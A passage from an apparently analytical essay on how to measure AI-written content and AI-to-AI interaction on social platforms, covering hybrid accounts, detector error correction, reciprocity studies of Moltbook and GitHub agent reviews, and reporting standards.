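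The Rogan-Gladen correction could account for these errors if researchers knew how often they occurred, but Li had no accounts known to be prompted or unprompted. If the rule identifies 30% of unprompted agents and wrongly includes 5% of prompted ones, the corrected share of unprompted agents is 41%. If it identifies 60% and wrongly includes 14%, the corrected share is 3%. The published results don't rule out either pair of rates.

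Li rightly suggests an experiment with agents whose prompts researchers control. Some agents would run for two weeks without prompts, and others would receive one or ten a day, all with the skipped posts and outages of normal use. The results would show how often agents in each group fall below 0.5. The experiment would not cover owners who rewrite an agent's instructions without changing its schedule.

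## How do hybrid accounts change estimates of who interacts with whom?

Estimates of how often AI systems interact with each other are more sensitive to how accounts are classified than estimates of prevalence are, because they depend on the status of both accounts in every exchange. In the earlier example population (600 human accounts, 300 hybrids with an AI share of 0.5 and 100 fully AI accounts), changing the definition of an AI account changes prevalence by a factor of 4 and the share of exchanges between AI accounts by a factor of 16.

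### Both accounts matter

If all 1,000 accounts write equally often and reply to each other at random, the chance that a reply connects two AI accounts is the square of the prevalence of AI accounts. The last two rows of the table use the narrow detector, which flags 20% of hybrids, and the broad detector, which flags 80%.

| What counts as AI | Share of accounts or messages | AI-to-AI contact |
|---|---|---|
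| Fully AI accounts only | 10% | 1% |
| Accounts with any AI writing | 40% | 16% |
| Messages, each AI-written with probability equal to the account's AI share | 25% | 6.25% |
| The narrow detector's corrected figure | 16% | 2.6% |
| The broad detector's corrected figure | 36% | 13% |

The two detectors' prevalence estimates differ by a factor of 2.25, and their estimates of AI-to-AI contact by a factor of 5.

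Real accounts don't choose their contacts at random, so researchers also need to know which accounts are in contact. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, extend the Rogan-Gladen approach to pairs. For each true kind of pair, they multiply the two accounts' error rates to find how often a classifier would produce each combination of labels. They then solve these equations for the true share of each kind of pair.

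Hybrids affect this correction in the same way as the correction for single accounts. If A₁ and A₂ are the AI shares of two accounts in contact, and the detector's errors on them are independent, the result is:

**corrected AI-to-AI share = average of h(A₁) × h(A₂) over all contacts**

The detector gives each account a weight, h. A contact between two hybrids counts as 0.75 of an AI-to-AI contact with the broad detector and 0.04 with the narrow one. If accounts replied only to their own kind, the corrected figure would rise from 13% to 33% with the broad detector and from 2.6% to 11% with the narrow one, although the accounts themselves had not changed.

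Classification errors can badly distort network estimates even when there are only two classes. Berry and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which members of a 20% minority interacted mostly with each other. They measured this with Coleman's homophily index, which is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when all contact stays within the group. A classifier that mislabelled 20% of each group raised the minority's apparent size to about 30% and lowered the index from 0.42 to about 0.07, so a fairly closed group looked almost fully mixed.

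The correction removed nearly all of this bias but made the estimates more variable. When the classifier mislabelled 30% of people, the corrected share of contacts within the minority had a larger typical error than the uncorrected one. The method also assumes that researchers know the error rates exactly.

Multiplying error rates is valid only if mistakes about one account are unrelated to mistakes about its contacts. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It gives the example of a classifier that labels everyone called Leslie a woman. If most people called Leslie in one community are men, the classifier mislabels people who know each other. In the paper's simulations, three classifiers had almost the same accuracy on individuals, with AUCs between 0.846 and 0.853, but their average bias in estimating homophily ranged from 0.8% to 17.6%.

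Hybrids could easily create such clusters of errors. If members of a programming forum often polish their comments with AI, a detector may label both people in many conversations as AI. A check on randomly chosen accounts from the whole site could miss the cluster.

### Which messages does the AI write?

Even if we knew exactly what share of each account's writing came from AI, we could not determine how much AI-to-AI contact takes place. Suppose every account writes equal numbers of original posts and replies, and each reply answers a randomly chosen post. If hybrids use AI for a random half of everything they write, AI writes 25% of posts and 25% of replies, and 6.25% of all replies are AI-written replies to AI-written posts.

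Now suppose that hybrids let AI write all their posts and write all their replies by hand. Their AI share is still 0.5. AI now writes 40% of posts, from the hybrids and the fully AI accounts, but only 10% of replies. AI-to-AI replies fall to:

0.40 × 0.10 = 4%

Knowing the AI shares of posts and replies separately would not be enough either, since people may decide whether to use AI after seeing what they are answering. In the last two rows below, AI writes half of the hybrids' posts and half of their replies, as in the first row.

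| How hybrids use AI | AI-to-AI replies |
|---|---|
| For a random half of posts and replies | 6.25% |
| For all posts and no replies | 4% |
| For every reply to an AI post, and a third of replies to human posts | 10% |
| For no replies to AI posts, and two thirds of replies to human posts | 2.5% |

The unit of analysis therefore has to be a reply paired with the message it answers, and researchers need to know who or what wrote each.

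In *Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels*, Airoldi, Blei and colleagues (2007) describe a statistical model with a similar structure, in which each member of a network belongs partly to several groups and takes on one group's role in each interaction. They applied it to 18 novice monks whom a researcher had asked about their likes, dislikes and other relations. The results showed three groups, close to the factions the researcher had described, and some monks with ties to more than one group.

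This model allows graded status, but it infers groups from who is connected to whom, not from a detector's results. A group it finds on a social media site might share an interest in football and have nothing to do with AI. *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) adds that the model's main purpose is to estimate each member's overall mix of groups, and that the roles in individual interactions are secondary. It also reports the criticism that the model draws the two roles in a pair independently, which is unrealistic for many networks. For hybrid accounts, assuming independent roles and random contact would give the 6.25% in the first row and miss the other three patterns.

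The two papers by Berry and colleagues have the opposite limitation, because they deal with classification errors but assume two classes. One recommendation from their 2020 paper could still work for hybrids, which is to label a random sample of connected pairs, then fit a regression that predicts a pair's label from the features of both members. The average prediction is unbiased if the regression's errors sum to zero across the network, whether or not the labels are limited to 0 and 1.

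Researchers could sample replies and multiply the share of each reply that AI wrote by the AI-written share of the post it answers. If AI wrote 60% of the post's words and 50% of the reply's, the result would be 0.3, which is the chance that a word drawn at random from the post and one drawn at random from the reply are both AI-written.

Researchers again have to get the records, now from two owners for each reply. If 60% of owners agree to share theirs, and their decisions are unrelated, researchers can label only 36% of the sampled replies. Measuring rare kinds of contact also requires large samples. If 1% of replies connect two fully AI accounts, a random sample of 400 replies contains only about four such replies.

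### Mixed reviews on GitHub

Code review on GitHub shows how much the treatment of mixed cases can matter. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' requests and 65% of the people's received at least one recorded review. The table covers only the reviewed requests.

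| Who reviewed the request? | Agent-authored (6,835) | Human-authored (3,650) |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Agents and people | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Only people | 8.08% | 25.21% |

AI-to-AI review accounts for 58% of agents' reviewed requests if every reviewer must be an agent, and 92% if one agent reviewer is enough. Agents' requests are 5 percentage points more likely than human-authored requests to have only agent reviewers, and 17 points more likely to have at least one agent reviewer.

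Counting comments avoids the mixed category, since each comment comes from one account. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' requests and 56% of those on people's. But Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's requests. Apart from these instructions and commands to other automated tools, human comments make up 18% of all comments on agents' requests and 41% on people's, and some of those are short remarks such as "thanks".

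These figures describe recorded activity by accounts that appear to be human or automated. Duma and colleagues used account names and mentions of AI tools to identify 1,044 requests created by automated agents, which they removed from the human group. Their search would miss an agent that left neither clue, and a review that a person copied from ChatGPT would count as human. They also note that maintainers may read code without leaving a comment.

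A hybrid account can also hide the interaction between its owner and its agent. Gao and colleagues counted accepted pull requests with no comment or review from anyone except AI bots and the account that opened the request. These made up 79.0% of accepted requests in their human-plus-AI group, 19.8% in the human-only group and less than 2% in the AI-only group.

The low figure for the AI-only group may partly come from the counting rule. If an agent opens a request from its own account, comments from the developer who assigned the task count as outside feedback. If the agent works through the developer's account, the same comments count as the author's own. The developer may also give the feedback privately before the request is opened. The same collaboration can therefore be recorded as contact between a person and an AI system in one project and as no contact in another.

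### Replies and threads on Moltbook

Several teams have measured reciprocity on Moltbook, meaning the share of ties between accounts that run in both directions. The results range from about 1% to 20%. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found the highest value in the site's first three and a half days. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports 1.0%, but it counts each pair of accounts once, while the others count each direction separately. The table applies the same formula to all four:

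reciprocity = 2 × pairs with ties in both directions / all directed ties

| Study | Pairs with ties in both directions | Directed ties | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 6,899 | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 18,855 | 1,151,825 | 3.3% |
| *Fast Response or Silence* | 1,621 | 164,051 | 2.0% |
| Li | 371 | 68,207 | 1.1% |

Part of the gap between Holtz and Li probably comes from how they define a tie. Holtz includes replies to comments, so if one agent comments on another's post and the second replies, the tie is reciprocal. Li counts only comments on another agent's posts, so the same exchange is not reciprocal unless the second agent also comments on a post by the first.

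Missing comments also lower measured reciprocity, because a two-way tie looks one-way when either direction is missing. If a study records a random fraction q of directed ties, measured reciprocity is q times the true value. Li's data contain 11.6% of the comments posted during the study, and 39% of those have no author name. Keeping a random 11.6% of ties would reduce Holtz's reciprocity figure from 19.7% to 2.3%. Li's collection was not random, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect.

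Li's reciprocity calculation includes every account in the network, although Li presents the low result as a property of autonomous agents. Restricting the calculation to autonomous agents would require a timing classification for both accounts in each pair. Only 17.6% of accounts had one, so if accounts interacted at random, both would be classified in about 3% of pairs. The classification is also based only on the timing of posts, but every tie in the network is a comment. An owner might prompt an agent's posts but let it comment on its own.

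The evidence that conversations on Moltbook are shallow is more consistent and doesn't depend on deciding which accounts are autonomous. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. In Ayan's much larger collection of 11.25 million comments, 93.4% answered a post directly, and the longest chain had seven levels. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that most chains ended after the second comment. Ayan also found that 0.16% of posts received 52.8% of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a few accounts. Counting messages instead of accounts would therefore give those few accounts a very large influence on any estimate of AI-to-AI contact.

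Because long exchanges are so rare, Li had only 267 threads in which a comment had received a reply. Li used them to test whether human influence fades as agents respond to each other, comparing threads started by "human-influenced" accounts with those started by "autonomous" ones. Li reports that the human-influenced threads averaged 24.31 comments, compared with 14.68 for the autonomous ones. The test statistic for this difference would require at least 143,000 posts, so the comparison must cover far more than the 267 threads. The difference may also reflect when each group posted, since the autonomous share changed greatly after the shutdown.

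To measure fading influence, Li fitted exponential curves to features such as the average length of messages at each level. The reported half-lives are 0.58 levels for human-influenced threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones. The published word counts don't follow such curves:

| Thread started by | Original post | First-level comments | Second-level comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-influenced account | 119 words | 65 words | 16 words |
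| Autonomous account | 67 words | 68 words | 38 words |

If the half-life is 0.58 levels, each drop should be about 30% as large as the one before. In human-influenced threads, the first drop is 54 words, so the second should be about 16, but it is 49. In autonomous threads, the average length rises slightly before it falls. Message length is also a weak measure of human influence, since people and agents may both write short replies to long posts.

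## Which quantities can a field study estimate instead?

Researchers can measure how much AI contributes to what accounts write, what people read, or how operators run their accounts, even if they can't determine how many accounts are AI. These quantities have definite values even when many accounts are hybrids, but the values can differ greatly because the quantities measure different things. The mean AI share and the AI share of posts are usually the easiest to estimate, since neither requires classifying accounts.

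### Measuring how much AI writes

The earlier population has 600 human accounts, 300 hybrids with an AI share of 0.5, and 100 fully AI accounts. Suppose human accounts post twice a day, hybrids four times, and fully AI accounts ten times. Posts by human accounts get 50 views each, posts by hybrids get 100, and posts by fully AI accounts get 10. A hybrid's AI-written posts get as many views as its handwritten ones.

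| Quantity | Question it answers | Data it needs | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fully AI accounts | How many accounts contain no human writing? | Each sampled account's status | 10% |
| Share of accounts with any AI writing | How many accounts use AI to write at all? | Each sampled account's status | 40% |
| Shares in ordered categories | How many accounts use AI for none, some or all of their posts? | Each sampled account's category | 60%, 30% and 10% |
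| Prevalence curve | How many accounts have an AI share of at least c, for every c? | Each sampled account's AI share | 40% up to c = 0.5, then 10% |
| Mean AI share | How much of the average account's writing comes from AI? | One random post from each sampled account | 25% |
| AI share of posts | How much of what accounts publish comes from AI? | A random sample of posts | 47% |
| AI share of views | How much of what people see comes from AI? | Posts with view counts | 37% |

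The figures for posts and views come from adding up each group's daily output:

AI share of posts = (600 + 1,000) / (1,200 + 1,200 + 1,000) = 47%

AI share of views = (60,000 + 10,000) / (60,000 + 120,000 + 10,000) = 37%

Ordered categories are the smallest change from two classes. Their main weakness is that somebody has to choose the boundaries. If the categories for AI-written content are "none", "some" and "all", a single AI-written comment moves a human account into "some", and a single human-written comment does the same to an automated account. Categories such as "under 5%" and "over 95%" AI-written are more stable.

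A prevalence curve reports the share of accounts at or above each threshold of AI share, so researchers don't have to choose boundaries and readers can look up the threshold they care about. The area under the curve is the mean AI share, because an account with an AI share of 0.5 counts towards every threshold from 0 to 0.5. In the example, the area is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

Collecting only a few posts per account distorts the curve. If the hybrids use AI for a random half of their posts and a study collects two posts from each, about 75 of the 300 will appear fully human and another 75 will appear fully AI. Even with a perfect detector, the study would then estimate the share of fully AI accounts at 17.5% instead of 10%. The mean AI share would stay at 25%.

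Very different populations can have the same mean, however. It would also be 25% if every account used AI for a quarter of its posts, or if a quarter of the accounts were fully AI and the rest human. A single editing score for a text has the same weakness. Bao and colleagues found that when prompts asked for heavier polishing, the estimated share of edited words rose steadily, while the estimated strength of each edit changed little.

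The AI share of posts describes a platform's output well, but a few prolific accounts can dominate it. On Moltbook, a count of posts would mainly reflect the short token commands.

Weighting by views measures exposure better and can change the result a lot. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ranks websites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to them. In August 2026, an estimated 11.6% of pages on the most central sites contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The most central group has only 2.7% of the pages, so it hardly affects the overall figure of about 24%. If people spend much of their time on central sites, AI text probably makes up less of what they read. PageRank can substitute for missing view counts because it approximates where someone following links at random would spend their time, but real readers also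 use search engines and bookmarks.

One popular post can change the AI share of views. In the example, adding a post with 190,000 views would raise the share from 37% to 68% if AI wrote it, or lower it to 18% if a person did. Software can also generate views, so a high count does not always mean many people saw the post.

### Measuring who runs the accounts

Measuring only who wrote the posts misses people like Sobieski, who wrote his own but used a scheduler to publish them while he slept. A field study can also estimate quantities that describe how operators run their accounts.

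**Time in automated operation** is the share of an account's active hours or days when software runs it without a person. If software runs each hybrid in the example five days a week and each fully AI account every day, the average across all 1,000 accounts is (300 × 5/7 + 100) / 1,000 = 31%. The best data are logs of when each program started and stopped. Daily detector labels, like those Ng and colleagues collected, are a weaker substitute.

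Averaging daily labels is safer than counting how often they change, because researchers can correct an average for detector errors. Suppose a detector mislabels 10% of human days and 10% of automated days. Averaged over many fully human accounts, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimated share of automated days of (0.10 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0, which is correct. The main weakness is the choice of time window, since a person and a scheduler can both post on the same day, and nobody may be running the account in the hours between posts.

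**Human interventions per action** measures how closely people supervise an agent. It requires the operator's logs, and researchers have to decide what counts as an intervention, what counts as an action, and how to average across agents. If one agent takes 10 actions with one intervention and another takes 1,000 actions with ten, the average of the two agents' rates is 5.5%, but the rate across all their actions is 1.1%. The main weakness of this measure is that it counts a careful correction the same as a careless click.

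**The number of operators** is the number of people or organisations that run the accounts. If five operators each run 20 of the fully AI accounts in the example, and every other account has its own operator, there are 905 operators. Only 0.6% of them run fully AI accounts, although 10% of accounts are fully AI. A random sample of accounts over-represents operators with many accounts, so each sampled account should count as one divided by the number of accounts its operator runs. This requires ownership records, and any hidden common ownership inflates the estimate.

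**The degree of coordination** between accounts is useful when researchers care more about a joint campaign than about who or what wrote each post. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) measures it on a continuous scale from public posts. The study covers the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most, which were about 1% of the accounts in its data but shared 39% of the tweets.

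Their method compares the tweets that each pair of accounts retweeted, giving more weight to unpopular ones, because two accounts are less likely to both retweet an unpopular tweet by chance. It then links similar accounts and keeps only the statistically meaningful links. It removes these from weakest to strongest and looks for communities at each step. A degree of coordination of 0.9 means that only the strongest 10% of links remain.

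A community of campaigners against a British tax charge stayed almost intact up to a coordination cut-off of about 0.9, while the large Labour community shrank steadily as the cut-off rose. Using a single cut-off would have affected these groups very differently. Coordination also had almost no correlation with scores from Botometer, a bot detector, so counting bots would have been a poor way to estimate coordination.

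This scale ranks links within one dataset, so the strongest tenth always scores 0.9 or more, even if every pair of accounts becomes less similar. To compare years or platforms, researchers would also need to report the similarity values. The measure compares retweets, so it could miss the campaigns that Kunst and colleagues describe, in which an app writes a different caption for each supporter. A measure that compared topics and posting times might find them.

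Coordination alone doesn't show deception or harm. Activists coordinate openly, and Nizzoli and colleagues cite a test by Vargas and colleagues in which existing network measures could not distinguish activists and fans from deceptive campaigns. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Da San Martino and Conti, 2021) therefore combines coordination with a separate measure of propaganda for tweets about the same election.

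### Recovering AI shares from detector scores

To estimate a prevalence curve from detector scores, researchers need calibration cases with known AI shares, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They can build test accounts by combining posts of known origin or use logged writing sessions like those behind AITDNA. The cases should include accounts that alternate between human and AI posts and accounts whose individual posts mix human and AI text.

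Researchers can then look for the mix of AI shares that best explains the observed scores. Bunse, Moreo and colleagues (2023) study this problem for ordered categories, such as star ratings, in *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification*. They show that it is the same problem as unfolding in physics, where researchers reconstruct the distribution of a quantity from imperfect measurements.

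The reconstruction can be very unstable. Suppose a detector sorts accounts into three score bands at these rates:

| Type of account | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Fully AI | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Human and fully AI accounts both land in the middle band 10% of the time, so:

middle-band share = 10% + 6% × hybrid share

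For the example population, the detector should place 118 of the 1,000 accounts in the middle band, which gives the correct hybrid share of 30%. But in a random sample of 1,000 accounts, that count has a standard error of about 10. Ten more accounts in the middle band would raise the estimated hybrid share to 47%, and ten fewer would lower it to 13%.

The estimate of the mean AI share is much more stable. With these rates, it is 0.5 + (high-band share − low-band share) / 1.8, or 25%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The detector can hardly distinguish 300 hybrids from 150 human and 150 fully AI accounts, but both groups have the same mean AI share.

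Reducing the standard error of the hybrid share from 17 points to 2 would take about 72,000 accounts. Even then, small calibration errors would matter. If the detector gave 14% of hybrids a middle score instead of 16%, the estimated hybrid share would be 20% regardless of sample size.

Bunse and colleagues make such estimates more stable by favouring smooth distributions, in which neighbouring categories are about equally common. This improved results in their experiments, which included product reviews and telescope observations. Smoothing may suit AI shares less well, because many accounts probably have a share of exactly 0 or 1, and it would count some of them in neighbouring categories. A study could instead estimate the two end categories separately and smooth only the categories between them.

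### Bounds when only flags are available

Studies often publish only the share of accounts that their detector flagged. An exact estimate then requires strong assumptions, but weaker ones can still narrow the range of possible answers, which is called partial identification. *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) starts from the same kind of equation as the Rogan-Gladen correction, in which a table of error rates links the true shares to the observed ones. With Molinari's method, researchers can use any restrictions they can justify instead of exact error rates, and find every value of the target quantity that fits both the restrictions and the data.

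For hybrid accounts, one reasonable restriction is that the detector never becomes less likely to flag an account as its AI share rises. If researchers know the flag rate at 0 and at some threshold c, this gives an upper bound on the prevalence curve:

**share of accounts with A ≥ c ≤ (flagged share − g(0)) / (g(c) − g(0))**

The bound holds because the detector flags accounts above the threshold at a rate of at least g(c) and the others at a rate of at least g(0). In the example, the broad detector flagged 34.4% of accounts, with g(0) = 2% and g(0.5) = 80%. At most (0.344 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 42% of accounts therefore have an AI share of 0.5 or more, and the true figure is 40%. The narrow detector, which flags only 20% of such hybrids, gives an upper bound of 80%.

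The two detectors can also bound the mean AI share. If calibration shows that the broad detector always gives a hybrid at least as much weight as its AI share, and that the narrow detector never gives it more than that share, the mean lies between the narrow detector's corrected figure of 16% and the broad detector's 36%.

Another option is to assume a limit on the total number of errors. *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (2009) does this for ten European countries by capping the probability of misclassifying a person as poor or non-poor, along with making other assumptions. Poverty is a useful comparison because the poverty rate also comes from applying a threshold to a continuous quantity.

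In the example, the broad detector flagged 34.4% of accounts. If it misclassifies at most 10% of accounts, the true prevalence is between 24.4% and 44.4%. Whether the detector meets that 10% limit depends on how an AI account is defined. If any AI writing is enough, it misclassifies 8% of accounts, and the true prevalence of 40% is within the range. If only fully AI accounts count, it misclassifies 26%, and the true prevalence of 10% is outside the range.

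### Checking a subsample against records

Researchers who have records for a random subsample don't need to know the response curve. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) compares several ways to combine a classifier's results with a smaller set of hand-labelled cases. One, multiple imputation, treats the true status of the unlabelled cases as missing data.

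A simpler version works for the mean AI share. Suppose researchers run the broad detector on a very large sample from a platform with the example's mix of accounts, and obtain logs for 400 randomly chosen accounts. On average, the logs would show an AI share of 61.6% among flagged accounts and 5.8% among unflagged ones. The researchers then weight these two figures by how common each group is:

0.344 × 61.6% + 0.656 × 5.8% = 25%

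The standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.7 from the 400 logs alone. Adding the detector therefore improves precision as much as collecting logs for roughly 670 more accounts would. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this estimate stays valid even if the detector responds oddly to hybrids, because the logs show what the flagged and unflagged accounts contain.

The method needs logs from a random sample, and people who hide their AI use may refuse to share theirs. Platforms could provide logs of automated posting without asking each owner, but they usually can't tell when text was copied from a chatbot. Researchers can ask about copying in a survey, though people may forget or conceal it. Linking survey answers to platform logs for the same accounts would help reveal both problems.

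Watermarks, hidden patterns that a model adds to its output, may become another source. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the final European code of practice on marking AI content. AI companies that sign it must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and give independent researchers free access to detection tools. Many social media posts are shorter than 200 tokens, heavy rewriting may remove a watermark, and some models will not add one. A watermark count will therefore probably give only a lower bound on AI writing, as long as false matches are rare.

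### When are two classes enough?

Some studies have good reasons to keep a yes-or-no classification. The strongest is that disclosure and enforcement rules require a decision about whether a post needs a label.

The European Commission (2026) draws such a line in its guidelines on the EU AI Act's transparency rules. AI companies must make their systems' output detectable as AI-generated, and text still counts as AI-generated if it includes human writing. The rule exempts grammar correction, minor polishing and translation, but covers summaries and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. BeetleB's corrections and Ana's translated post about the bus service would probably be exempt, even though a model chose every English word in Ana's post. Ben's retyped answer would not be exempt. The guidelines also exclude source code, so MJ Rathbun's blog post could need to be marked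 as AI-generated, while its proposed code change would not.

Two classes are the right choice for a study of how much content the rule covers, if the researchers calibrate their detector on cases near the legal boundary. A cut-off on the share of AI-written words would not be enough, because it would classify Ana's post as AI. Some cases will still be uncertain, because the guidelines require assessing case by case whether a change is substantial.

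A legal classification may also depend on facts that are not in the text. The AI Act separately requires publishers to label AI text on matters of public interest, with an exception for text under human editorial control. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, a cursory check does not qualify, and publishers lose the exception if AI materially changes the text after approval. One article could therefore need a label while an identical one does not. Freshfields notes that the code of practice requires publishers to document their review process but not each review, so researchers may be unable to tell which articles qualify.

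A label that divides content into two classes may not match what people understand by it. In May 2024, Meta began labelling content "Made with AI". Even content with minor AI edits received the label, which surprised many creators, according to Meta's account in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, published by Partnership on AI. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content that people had made or edited with AI tools. In advertisements, Meta uses the label for images that its generative AI tools created or "materially edited", but it labels unpaid posts differently. A count of labelled images would therefore combine different definitions unless it separated advertisements from other posts.

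The second reason to use two classes is that measuring a trend requires consistent categories. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* can compare 71 snapshots of the web because it uses one definition throughout. If the detector's response to mixed text stays the same, a two-class series can reliably show that AI involvement is rising, but not which kind, since new hybrids can raise the figure while the number of fully AI accounts stays the same. Researchers can check whether the detector's response has changed by testing the detector each year on new mixed texts from current models.

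Sorting accounts into two classes also causes little error when hybrids are rare. As long as the detector flags hybrids at a rate between its rates for human and fully AI accounts, the corrected figure can't differ from the fully AI share by more than the share of hybrids. If hybrids make up 2% of accounts, the error is at most 2 percentage points, apart from sampling and calibration error. That is small when 30% of accounts are fully AI, but when only 1% are, the broad detector would give a corrected figure of 2.7%, almost three times the true share.

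Hybrid accounts can be rare and still produce many of the posts or draw many of the views. If 20 of 1,000 accounts are hybrids that each post 40 times a day, and the rest each post twice a day, the hybrids produce 29% of all posts. A study that relies on hybrids being rare should therefore check their share of what it counts, whether that is accounts, posts or views.

### What should a study report?

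A single corrected percentage is hard to convert into any other quantity, because the correction combines the detector's results with assumptions about hybrids. Other researchers can make their own conversion if a study reports:

- the population, unit and period, including any minimum length or activity, and how many cases it left unclassified;
- how its definition treats light corrections, translations, paraphrases and scheduled human posts;
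- the number of cases the detector flagged before any correction, for each group and, if possible, each score band;
- the detector's version and cut-off, how many posts it checked per account, and how many flags were enough to classify an account as AI;
- the detector's flag rate at several known AI shares, with the number of calibration cases at each and how the person and the model divided the writing;
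- the number of posts and views per account, reported separately for flagged and unflagged accounts.

Suppose a study of the example population reports only that 36% of accounts are AI. If the platform later reveals that 10% of accounts are fully AI, a reader still can't tell how many are hybrids. But if the study also reports that the broad detector flagged 34.4% of accounts, and that its flag rates are 2% at an AI share of 0, 80% at 0.5 and 92% at 1, the reader can calculate:

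hybrid share = (0.344 − 0.02 − 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.78 = 30%

This assumes that most hybrids have an AI share near 0.5. If the platform also publishes how often each kind of account posts, the reader can calculate that AI writes 47% of posts.
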